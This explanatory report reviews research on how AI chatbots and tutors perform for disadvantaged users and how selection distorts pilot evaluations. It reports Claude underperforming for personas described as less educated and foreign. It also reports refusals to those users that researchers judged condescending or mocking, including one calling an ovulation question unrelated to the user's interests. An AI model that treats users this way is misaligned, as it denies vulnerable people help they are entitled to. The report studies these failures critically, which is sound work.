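*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested whether language models' answers to multiple-choice questions changed when a short biography of the user came first. It used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard PhD. Another, written in broken English, described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village and had little schooling.

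One comparison used pairs of biographies that differed in education but gave the same hobbies and other details. The table shows the share of science questions that each model answered correctly.

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.2% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 94.1% | 95.4% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8% | 96.0% | 77.0% |
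| American, little education | 91.7% | 96.2% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, little education | 69.3% | 95.4% | 66.0% |

Claude did far worse for the Iranian with little education than for anyone else, while GPT-4's scores hardly changed. Llama 3 did much worse with any biography, including the highly educated American's, so the extra text may simply have confused this small model. With other biographies and on the misconception questions, all three models did somewhat worse for less educated users and non-native speakers. But the results were unstable: a different pair of biographies of Iranians with little education reduced Claude's science score only to about 80%. In the matched comparison, Llama 3 also did better on misconceptions for the Iranian with little education (50.1%) than with no biography (44.1%).

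Across both sets of questions, Claude also refused to answer foreign users with little education 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Americans with little education and 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. Claude told one user that a question about when ovulation occurs was unrelated to the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. It answered the same question correctly for everyone else.

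The set-up may have caused some of these failures. Asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It seems to have treated the biography as a character to play, and a model playing someone with little schooling will get science questions wrong. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. However, some chatbots now store details from earlier conversations, so a model may have information about a user's background even if the user doesn't mention it again.

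All three models are now old. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a January 2026 test that looked for similar differences in a newer product by changing the patient's race, sex and barriers to care in each written case. In clear-cut urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency for 17.0% of patients described as Black and 14.3% of patients whose race the prompt did not mention. It did the same for 17.0% of women and 14.3% of men. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the true difference by race could plausibly be anything from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them. The percentages also rest on only 14 written cases, and the test did not vary education or fluency in English.

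Reassurance from friends or family had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were both acceptable, the tool's recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses when the patient mentioned such reassurance and 3.3% when they did not. People without a doctor may have only their relatives' opinions to report, so this could affect them more. But 30 of the 32 recommendations that shifted after reassurance were still acceptable, and reassurance had no significant effect in clear-cut cases.

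### Questions in other languages

Newer models have largely closed a performance gap between English and Persian that used to disadvantage many users. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) describes a test of four models on 433 engineering questions, each in both languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did 0.2 percentage points better in Persian, Grok 4 did 2.5 points better in English, and the differences for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell between these. The models got some questions right in only one language, but these cases were split about evenly between the two. For Grok 4, the data are also compatible with an English advantage of up to 6 points.

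Some of the gaps researchers measured earlier came from faults in the tests. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored 97.6% in English and 82.4% in French on the same questions. After the researchers corrected the translations and scoring, it scored 99.6% in English and at least 98.8% in each of the ten other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

These results don't contradict those of Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who changed the description of the user but left the questions in standard English. These results also come from well-written questions that contained everything the model needed. An immigrant who describes a dispute with a landlord in a second language may write less clearly and leave out important facts.

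### Facts that never reach the model

A model that can produce the right answer can still fail to help its user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios each, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a randomly chosen model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

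When Bean and colleagues gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using models, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies that it named one somewhat less than half the time.

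Communication failed in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so the success rate had already fallen by about 26 percentage points before participants gave their final answers. It fell by at least another 34 points because participants often left out the relevant condition the model had mentioned. Only 34% of the conditions the models suggested were relevant, compared with 39% of those participants listed, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

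In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people gave only part of the relevant information in their first message, and only 7 of them mentioned further symptoms later. Two participants given the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

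This experiment shows that people in general have trouble using a chatbot for medical advice, but it does not show that disadvantaged people have more trouble than others. Bean and colleagues recorded participants' education, fluency in English and experience with chatbots, and checked in a supplement whether these could have distorted the comparison, but their main article does not break down success rates by any of them. Every participant spoke English and could use a research website, so the people likely to struggle most were probably missing.

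There is some reason to expect larger losses among disadvantaged users. In the Stanford interviews about eviction, people new to chatbots typed the vaguest questions. Small differences at each stage would also compound. Suppose the same model raises the right condition in 80% of conversations with confident users and 60% of those with other users, and confident users then recognise it 60% of the time and the others 40%. The success rates would be 48% for confident users and 24% for the others.

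The participants were acting as patients, which could have biased the results in either direction. Real patients know their symptoms without checking a written scenario and have more reason to be careful, but they may also be too frightened or unwell to describe those symptoms clearly. The scenarios covered common conditions, so results could differ for rarer ones.

When patients give incomplete accounts, doctors ask questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients say and the information a model needs the "preformulation gap". The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctor's diagnosis based only on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one eventually accepted. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking anything misses the chance to take a history.

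Plain wording seems to matter less than missing facts. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 60 cases from the ChatGPT Health test in ordinary patient language, keeping every fact. A physician checked the rewrites. They gave both versions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models had to reply with one of four letters, they chose an acceptable level of urgency in 84.4% of responses to the patient wording and 81.8% of responses to the original. When they replied in their own words, the figures were 78.7% and 80.6%. Everyday language alone did little damage, though real patients would write less tidily than the rewrites.

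Missing medical information made a larger difference. Half of the 60 cases included findings such as blood tests or vital signs, and the other half described the same patients with only their symptoms and history. On the original prompts, the six models were 86.7% accurate with the findings and 76.9% accurate without them. The difference was greater for ChatGPT Health, which scored 77.9% with findings and 54.6% without them in clear-cut cases. It advised 95% of patients with minor complaints to see a doctor when they gave only symptoms and history, compared with 34% when they also supplied findings.

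People without a doctor are less likely to have recent test results, so they may more often be advised to see one unnecessarily. Yet some of this advice may be sensible. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the researchers removed the findings but kept the same correct answer. A patient with a sore throat can reasonably stay at home after a negative strep test, but may need the test if they haven't had it.

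### When the same answer is riskier

Advice to pay off a loan with all of one's savings might be sound for someone with a secure job but dangerous for someone who could lose theirs next month. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of risk in *Safe for Whom?* by keeping the answers the same and changing what the evaluator knew about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 48 questions about health and personal finance, which were based on Reddit posts and contained no personal details.

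People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice then wrote user profiles describing imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile listed 14 details, such as income and debt. OpenAI's o3 model rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood and severity of any harm and whether the answer contained adequate safeguards. It rated each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a client described in a profile.

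The same answers that scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. This happened with all three models, in both health and finance. For moderately vulnerable users, health advice scored about 4, while financial advice scored about the same as for a generic user. For users with low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 or 6.

Users might avoid some of this risk by telling the chatbot about their circumstances, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second study in which they added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. They used either the details that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five details for health and 3.75 for finance. Adding details raised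 the scores for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained between these scores and those from a judge who did not see the profile. Users may also disclose less in practice than they said they would.

The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge model's scores with those of doctors or financial advisers, though they did refine its instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples. A judge model told that a user is poor and ill may give an answer a lower score for not mentioning this, whether or not following the answer would hurt the user. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured that all three models showed the same pattern, but the same judge scored all three, so a bias in the judge would have produced the same agreement.

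The profiles may also have lowered the scores. Their writers had to describe the risks that unsafe advice would pose to each client, and highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The same advice is plausibly riskier for such people, so the direction of the result is probably right. The size of the drop is much less certain, and a score of 3 does not mean that a particular share of users would come to harm.

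The ChatGPT Health test illustrates this risk more concretely. The tool's judgment of urgency did not change detectably when patients said they had no insurance or transport. This is partly reassuring, because an asthma attack is no less urgent for someone who can't afford treatment. But a patient without transport also needs to know how to get to a doctor, and the test scored only urgency.

The evidence is also mixed on whether telling a chatbot more about oneself helps. In Kempermann and colleagues' study, details such as debt made the advice somewhat safer for vulnerable users. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment, Claude was less accurate when told of a user's poor schooling. The models were of different generations, which may explain the difference. The kind of detail may also matter, because debt is relevant to financial advice but a user's schooling doesn't change the correct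 answer to a science question.

### Warnings for people in crisis

People in severe distress are more likely to use AI for mental health support, so a chatbot's failures to recognise a crisis would affect a larger share of its users than of the general public. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner linking to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One case described a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 responses when he added normal test results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide.

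Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without such results. The banner never appeared in 10 of the 14 versions. The researchers describe the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing more reliably for people who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The banner clearly appeared inconsistently, but the conclusion that the pattern is inverted is shaky because nearly all the banners came from two of the seven scenarios.

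In every response to the man who had thought about taking pills, even when the helpline banner was missing, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers considered acceptable. But people who can't get an appointment that soon may need the helpline most.

### Worse answers but larger benefits

None of these studies measured whether disadvantaged users gain more from an AI system than other people do, even if it makes more errors when helping them. Kempermann and colleagues compared how safe the same advice was for vulnerable users and for other people, so a low safety score doesn't show that vulnerable users would be safer with no advice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared a model's answers with and without a biography of the user, but someone with little schooling might have found no answer without the model.

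The control group in Bean and colleagues' experiment is closer to the right comparison, because it shows what people can do without either a chatbot or a doctor. On average, the chatbots did not help people choose what to do. People who can find and understand the National Health Service website might therefore gain little from a chatbot. Those who struggle with such websites might gain more, but they might also find the chatbot harder to use, so the overall effect for them is uncertain.

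The best evidence that disadvantaged users can gain more comes from education, where weaker students have sometimes benefited from tutoring software at least as much as others once they were using it. But those students often had a teacher to keep them working, and a sick person using a chatbot alone has no one in that role.

### What newer models have improved

Newer models appear to handle emergencies better than ChatGPT Health's headline error rate of 51.6% suggested, but this depends on how researchers score the answers. That rate came from 16 versions of each of four emergency cases. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one version of each case to the six newer models, the models underrated the urgency in 17% of responses. ChatGPT Health had underrated it in one of those same four versions. All of the newer models' errors were on the asthma attack described without test results.

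When the cases were in patient language and the models could answer in their own words, the figure rose to 50%. But the answers counted as errors typically told the patient to get care the same day. The graders put them in the category for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours because going to the emergency department was not the main recommendation. When the models had to choose a letter in response to the same messages, the figure fell to 21%. A physician who reviewed a sample of difficult responses rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the emergency department was the only defensible choice for the asthma patient.

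The newer models' advice often depends on what the user does next. About 60% of the free-text answers told patients to seek more urgent care only under certain conditions, such as a high blood sugar reading, while 37% asked the patient a direct question. Conditional advice works well for someone who has a glucose meter, understands the reading and can get to a hospital. The models did tell the patient with diabetes to go to the emergency department if they could not check their levels. But a user who misreads the instructions could still come to harm, and a test that stops after one answer would not detect it.

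Better instructions may help. The share of cases in which GPT-5.3 Instant chose an acceptable level of urgency rose from 74.2% to 90.0% when a prompt asked it to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon it needs attention. This result comes from a single run, so the improvement might be smaller if the test were repeated.

None of this shows whether newer models serve disadvantaged patients as well as others. For the 60 cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used only the version in which the patient was a man of unstated race who reported no barriers to care and no reassurance from relatives. In a smaller test, they varied race, sex, barriers to care and reassurance, and gave two models all 16 versions of each of two emergencies, the asthma attack and the complication of diabetes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude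 Opus 4.6 recommended it for 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 diabetes versions, and its answers varied particularly when the patient mentioned reassurance. Two emergencies are too few to show how either model treats disadvantaged patients in general.

These results also don't show that people now communicate better with chatbots than Bean and colleagues' participants did in 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues used prepared messages and never let a patient reply.

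## How does selection distort pilot evaluations?

A pilot lets real people use an AI system, so it avoids some weaknesses of tests that use scripted messages or role-played patients. But the people in a pilot may differ from the target population in ways that affect how well the system serves them. Researchers choose where to run the pilot and whom to admit, some participants drop out, and the analysis may cover only the most enthusiastic users. Staff may also correct the system's mistakes during the pilot.

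The identity used earlier for error rates also gives the size of the distortion. Let b be a person's net benefit from using the system, s the chance that the pilot's results include them, and p the chance that they use the system after release. Then

average benefit in the pilot − average benefit among later users = Cov(b, s) / E[s] − Cov(b, p) / E[p].

The term with s measures selection into the pilot, and the term with p measures selection into use. They cancel if the pilot attracts and keeps the same mix of people as the released system. Running the pilot on a random sample of the population removes only the term with s. In the earlier worked example, such a pilot would have measured an error rate of 7.2%, but the rate among actual users was 9.3%.

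### Choice of site

The best evidence on choice of site comes from energy conservation. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied letters from the company Opower that gave American households energy-saving tips and compared their electricity use with their neighbours'. Electric utilities had tested the letters in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101.

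Allcott used data on more than 500,000 households at the first ten sites to try to predict the later results. He adjusted for differences such as house size and type of heating, but his two methods still overestimated the later savings by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly one third and one half, respectively. Adjusting for heating type made the prediction worse. More of the later households had electric heating, which was associated with larger savings at the first sites, so the method predicted that savings would rise.

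Each trial was randomised, so the distortion came from which utilities and households joined first. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with the households that used the most electricity. For-profit utilities tended to join late and achieved smaller savings, perhaps because their customers gave them less attention.

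Medical trials can have the same problem. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of surgery for hardening of an artery in the neck. Only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates could take part. Use of the surgery nearly doubled after the trials, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part. Some patients at those hospitals might have done better with drugs.

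AI systems have also performed worse in outside tests than in their developers' own. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) discusses a model that many American hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, Epic, reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for telling patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured 0.63 at a large academic health system. The change of setting may not fully explain the difference, because Lobentanzer also attributes it to how Epic evaluated the model.

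A school or clinic that volunteers for a pilot probably has enthusiastic staff and working equipment, so results from early sites will usually overstate how well the program would work elsewhere. But Allcott notes that the bias can go the other way if innovative organisations already run good programs of the same kind, leaving less for a new one to add. This is a particular concern where human services are scarce, because a pilot at a well-staffed clinic might overestimate the accuracy of a chatbot's advice elsewhere, yet underestimate its net benefit to people who have no clinic.

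### Excluding people at high risk

Trials of AI therapy often exclude the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that its researchers trained on examples of good psychotherapy. They gave 106 people unlimited access for four weeks and compared them with 104 people without access. On average, symptoms fell more among those with access.

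Participants had to have symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. But the researchers excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety and Eating Disorders*. Read literally, this rule would have admitted untreated people with the same conditions. The researchers may have applied it more broadly, since they used a standard questionnaire to measure suicide risk.

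Safety problems still occurred despite the exclusions. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* reports that staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts. Staff also corrected 13 inappropriate chatbot replies, including some that gave medical advice.

A study of Ash, an AI therapy app, had stricter rules. In *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,808 user records and analysed 305. They excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe drug or alcohol problems, or active suicidal thoughts serious enough to need an immediate referral. They also required at least one follow-up assessment, so the results leave out anyone who quit before then. If, for each person analysed,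 another suitable person had quit early without improving, the average improvement across both groups would be half the reported figure.

Trials of digital therapy frequently exclude people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, according to *Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, a review by Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues of trials from 2005 to 2024. Combining many trials does not fill this gap if they all leave out the same people. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of chatbots for depression and anxiety, also excluded people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders.

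Researchers should not expose people in danger to an untested chatbot, so there is a good ethical reason to exclude them from trials. But those people can use a chatbot once it is public, and in Ueda's survey they were especially likely to be heavy users. A trial without them cannot show how safe the chatbot is for them.

Excluding people with complex needs usually makes the error rate look too low, but it can also hide a benefit. In the earlier worked example, the error rate for people with complex needs was 20% with the tool and 50% without it. A pilot that excluded them would show an error rate of 4% with the tool, less than half the true rate among users. It would also show that the tool increased errors, because the error rate for people with simple needs was only 2% without it. The developer might then withdraw a tool that would have prevented 26 errors per 1,000 people.

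### Supervision during the trial

A pilot can mislead even with the right participants if they use a safer version of the system than the public will. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. When students got a mathematics question wrong, some received a written hint and others chatted with a tutor. In some chats, the LearnLM model drafted the replies, but one of 17 expert tutors checked every message and could change or replace it before the student saw it.

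Students answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat with supervised LearnLM, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after a written hint. The 5.5-percentage-point difference between supervised LearnLM and human tutors is uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point disadvantage to a 12.4-point advantage for supervised LearnLM.

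The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages and nothing harmful. This is good evidence that the model could do the mathematics, but a student's experience depends on the whole conversation. If each message independently had a 23.6% chance of a larger edit, 93% of ten-message conversations would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because edits are likely to cluster in difficult conversations.

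About 44% of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor said she overrode the model because students "just got frustrated" and lost all interest in the question. Without a tutor, those students might have stopped replying, and earlier research on tutoring suggests that struggling students are especially likely to give up on optional help. The trial was a fair test of AI supervised by a tutor, but it probably overestimates how well LearnLM would work alone, particularly for easily discouraged students.

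Other pilots include less obvious supervision. In the Khanmigo trial, for example, students worked in compulsory sessions with a teacher in the room.

### Dropout

Randomisation makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, but they may not stay that way if people drop out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, the courses that students in England take up to age 16. For four weeks, one group did a half-hour Medly activity each week, while the control group revised for the same time with any other resources they liked. Medly students scored an average of 13.95 out of 35 on the final test, compared with 11.39 for the controls, an effect of 0.33 standard deviations.

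Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last one. The control group lost 33.2% of its students and the Medly group 27.7%. Harrison and colleagues call their result an intention-to-treat estimate because they kept students in their assigned groups regardless of how much they used Medly. But the estimate leaves out everyone who missed the final test.

The direction of the bias depends on which students dropped out. If struggling students were more likely to drop out of the control group than the Medly group, the remaining controls would be unusually strong and the trial would understate Medly's effect. The trial would overstate the effect if stronger students were more likely to leave the control group.

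By a rough calculation, lower dropout in the Medly group means that it kept about 25 students who would probably have left if they had been controls. If scores follow a bell curve, removing these students would reduce the effect from 0.33 to about 0.18 if they were the group's highest scorers, or raise it to about 0.48 if they were its lowest. Unequal dropout alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but combined with bad luck in the random assignment, it could explain nearly all of it.

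The loss of almost a third of the students could also distort the result, even if the two groups had lost the same share, because the students who left might have gained less from Medly than those who stayed. If they would have gained nothing, the average effect for all 929 students would be about 0.23. A teacher who never held the final test would remove strong and weak students alike, but students who left because they had stopped revising might be the ones Medly helped least.

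### The "5 percent problem"

Developers often report results for people who used a product as much as they were supposed to. Harrison and colleagues found that Medly's apparent effect grew when they counted only students who had answered at least 10, 20 or 30 questions. They declined to treat this as evidence that more practice caused higher scores, because the analysis compares the most diligent Medly students with the entire control group.

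Khan Academy published a well-known result of this kind in 2022. *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups* (Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill) examined a program that uses students' test scores to choose their mathematics exercises. The study covered 181,359 students in 99 American school districts during the 2020–21 school year. Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes of practice a week, but few students practiced that much.

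| Weekly practice | Students | Share of students | Estimated effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74,328 | 41% | Not estimated |
| Under 15 minutes | 82,393 | 45% | Comparison group |
| 15–29 minutes | 16,051 | 9% | 0.15 |
| 30 minutes or more | 8,587 | 4.7% | 0.26 |

Laurence Holt called this pattern the "5 percent problem" in a 2024 Education Next article of the same name. He found that studies of three similar programs, DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL, also reported effects of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations for students who used them as recommended. A school that reads only the headline figure may expect all its students to improve that much. But if the estimates in the table are right and students who practised for less than 15 minutes gained nothing, the average gain across all 181,359 students was about 0.026 standard deviations, a tenth of the headline figure.

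The estimate of 0.26 may itself be too high. Students who practised more mathematics also improved more in reading, which the program did not teach, so they probably had other advantages, such as more help from their parents. Grimaldi and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the difference in reading from the difference in mathematics. This removes the effect of advantages that help equally in both subjects, but not of those specific to mathematics, such as a better mathematics teacher. Such advantages are a serious concern because teachers, schools and districts accounted for 57% of the variation in how much students practised.

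The heavy users were not especially privileged. Of those who practised for at least 30 minutes a week, 56% attended schools with many poor students, compared with 52% of all students. They were also much more likely to be in districts where at least a fifth of students were learning English (24% compared with 7%), although the program seemed to help less in those districts. By contrast, Holt reports that the heaviest users of Zearn, another mathematics program, in Washington, DC, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas.

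The 5% figure does not apply to every program. According to Education Next's *The Practice Problem*, the maker of i-Ready says that about 60% of students in the early grades and 40% in middle school meet its target, a target that covers only half the weeks in the school year. Low use doesn't always mean low motivation. Students who are furthest behind may miss sessions because a teacher pulls them out for small-group lessons, which could well help them more than the software.

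Khan Academy (2023) acknowledged that its 2020–21 findings gave "only weak causal evidence". A later Khan Academy study compared students with themselves a year earlier and found that five more hours of practice in a year went with an improvement of about 0.1 standard deviations. This comparison controls for lasting differences between students, such as a supportive family, but a student who practises more in one year may also be working harder at mathematics in general that year.

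### Motivation and AI feedback in chess

Changes in motivation are hard to measure, but records from Lichess, a free online chess site, offer a way to estimate their influence. Players can ask Stockfish, an AI program far stronger than any human, to review a game they have finished. It rates every move and shows the best one. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) used more than five years of data to study who asks for this feedback and whether it improves their play.

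Lichess records whether someone has reviewed a game but not who, so Riedl and Bogert used games against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly asked for the review. They collected 403,010 games by 52,251 people, covering up to the first 50 games each person played. They measured performance by the accuracy of a player's moves on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 88.

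Only 29% of players ever asked for feedback in these games. Players were about twice as likely to review a win as a loss (21% compared with 11%), although a loss probably offers more to learn from. Stronger players were more willing to review their losses.

Riedl and Bogert then looked at how each player's accuracy changed as they received more feedback, adjusting for the player's experience, the opponent's strength and other factors. The average effect of feedback was zero, but each reviewed loss was associated with a 0.05-point increase in later accuracy, and each reviewed win with a 0.05-point decrease. An analyst could easily have concluded that reviewing losses makes people better at chess, and that 20 such reviews add about a point of accuracy.

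But the players who reviewed their losses may have been trying harder. Riedl and Bogert tested this with a control function. They first predicted whether a player would ask for feedback, using circumstances that should affect use of the feature but not the player's progress. One was whether the player had used the feature before, because even keen players won't use a feature they don't know about. Another was how many games other people had reviewed that day, which could fall if the site had technical problems.

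The residual is the gap between a player's actual use of feedback and this prediction. A player who asked for more feedback than predicted was probably more motivated than usual. Riedl and Bogert added the residual to their analysis as a stand-in for motivation, so they were in effect comparing equally motivated players who differed in how easily they could get feedback. They made a similar correction for losing, based on each player's recent results and opponents, because a change in effort might affect both whether a player lost and whether they reviewed the game.

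If AI feedback itself teaches people, a player who receives it should improve more than an equally determined player who cannot get it because the site is having trouble. After the corrections, Riedl and Bogert estimated that reviewing losses, reviewing wins and reviewing games in general all had about zero effect. They conclude that motivated players would have improved just as much without the AI, for example by solving chess puzzles.

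This conclusion depends on the chosen circumstances being unrelated to progress, which is debatable. People may discover the review feature just when they become serious about chess, so having used it before may partly reflect motivation. The number of games other people review also depends on how busy the site is. Riedl and Bogert adjusted for players' experience and the day of the week, but this may not be enough. The main estimates also come from only 8,304 of the 52,251 players.

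The chess result may not extend to AI tutors either. Stockfish shows which move was best but doesn't explain why. Harrison and colleagues also found a benefit from Medly in a randomised trial. The chess study is strong evidence that people who seek out AI feedback differ from those who don't, but weaker evidence that the feedback is useless.

Selection can also distort estimates of who benefits. Before any correction for motivation, each review was associated with a larger improvement among stronger players (0.037 points) than among weaker ones (0.021). Stronger players also made better use of the feature by reviewing their losses. This looks like advantageous selection, but if the AI had no effect on anyone's play, selection could not have been advantageous in terms of net benefit, even though users were improving faster.

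### When selection makes a tool look harmful

Motivated users make a tool look better than it is because they would have improved anyway. Users in distress can make it look worse because they would have been worse off than non-users even without it.

A common depression questionnaire, which Hull and colleagues used, runs from 0 to 27, with 10 or more indicating at least moderate depression. Suppose that people who choose an AI therapy app start with an average score of 15. After six weeks with the app, their average is 10, but without it they would have improved only to 13. People who never use the app average 5. A survey after six weeks would show users scoring 5 points worse than non-users, so the app would appear to cause depression even though it had reduced users' scores by 3 points.

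Real surveys are open to this mistake. In Ueda's survey, people with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI weekly for support. An odds ratio is the same in either direction, so weekly users also had roughly 1.71 times the odds of such symptoms. Someone could therefore report the result as evidence that distressed people seek help from AI or that AI harms people's mental health, and the odds ratio can't be used to tell which is right.

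The Therabot trial avoided this problem by using a control group of people who also had symptoms of a mental health problem and were waiting for access. A comparison with the general public might well have made Therabot's users look worse off even after their symptoms had improved.

Comparing distressed users with their own earlier scores creates the opposite bias. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many then improve without treatment. Hull and colleagues had no control group, and they analysed only people who scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety at the start. Depression scores fell by 0.80 standard deviations, but some of that fall would probably have happened without Ash. People who used the app more also improved more, but this could be because the app helped them or because people who weren't improving stopped using it.

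An app with no effect at all could therefore look harmful in a survey of the public and helpful in its developer's own records.

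## Can a pilot be designed or corrected to predict results for the real users?

A developer whose pilot enrolled the wrong mix of people can correct the results by reweighting them. The developer sorts participants into groups, estimates the result for each group, and averages the estimates by each group's share of the target population instead of its share of the pilot. If group g makes up a share w_g of the target population and had an error rate of e_g in the pilot, then

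predicted error rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ.

In the earlier worked example, the error rate was 4% for people with simple needs and 20% for people with complex needs, who made up a third of actual users. Suppose only 5% of a pilot's participants have complex needs. The pilot's overall error rate would be 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%. Reweighting the two groups to match their shares of actual users gives the real rate, ⅔ × 4% + ⅓ × 20% = 9.3%.

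Reweighting can also change whether a tool appears to help or harm users overall. The tool in the example raised the error rate by 2 percentage points for people with simple needs and cut it by 30 points for people with complex needs. The average error rate would rise by 0.4 points across the pilot's participants but fall by 8.7 points across the real users.

The developer needs to know what share of real users each group will make up, and a pilot cannot show this when the people running it choose the participants. The error rate would be 7.2% if people with complex needs made up a fifth of users and 12% if they made up half. Surveys of take-up can help the developer estimate the shares before release, and records from a gradual release can later replace those estimates.

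### What reweighting assumes

Reweighting works only if, within each group, people in the pilot and people in the target population would get the same average result. The groups must therefore account for every trait that both affects the result and differs between the two populations. Traits that affect the result but are equally common in both can be left out, according to *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (2020), a review of these methods.

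"Complex needs" could easily be too broad a group. The people with complex needs who join a pilot may be the ones with a relative to help them type or the patience to answer a chatbot's questions. If the error rate for those outside the pilot were 30% instead of 20%, the true error rate among users would be 12.7%, not 9.3%. A developer can't detect this difference from the pilot's data, which contain no results for people who stayed out, but can still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences* (2019) develops a formal version of this approach.

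The method also requires every group in the target population to appear in the pilot. Unlike the first assumption, this one can in principle be checked by comparing the characteristics of the two populations. For example, a trial cannot be reweighted to represent people at risk of obesity if their body mass index values fall outside the range of its participants (*A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications*, 2022).

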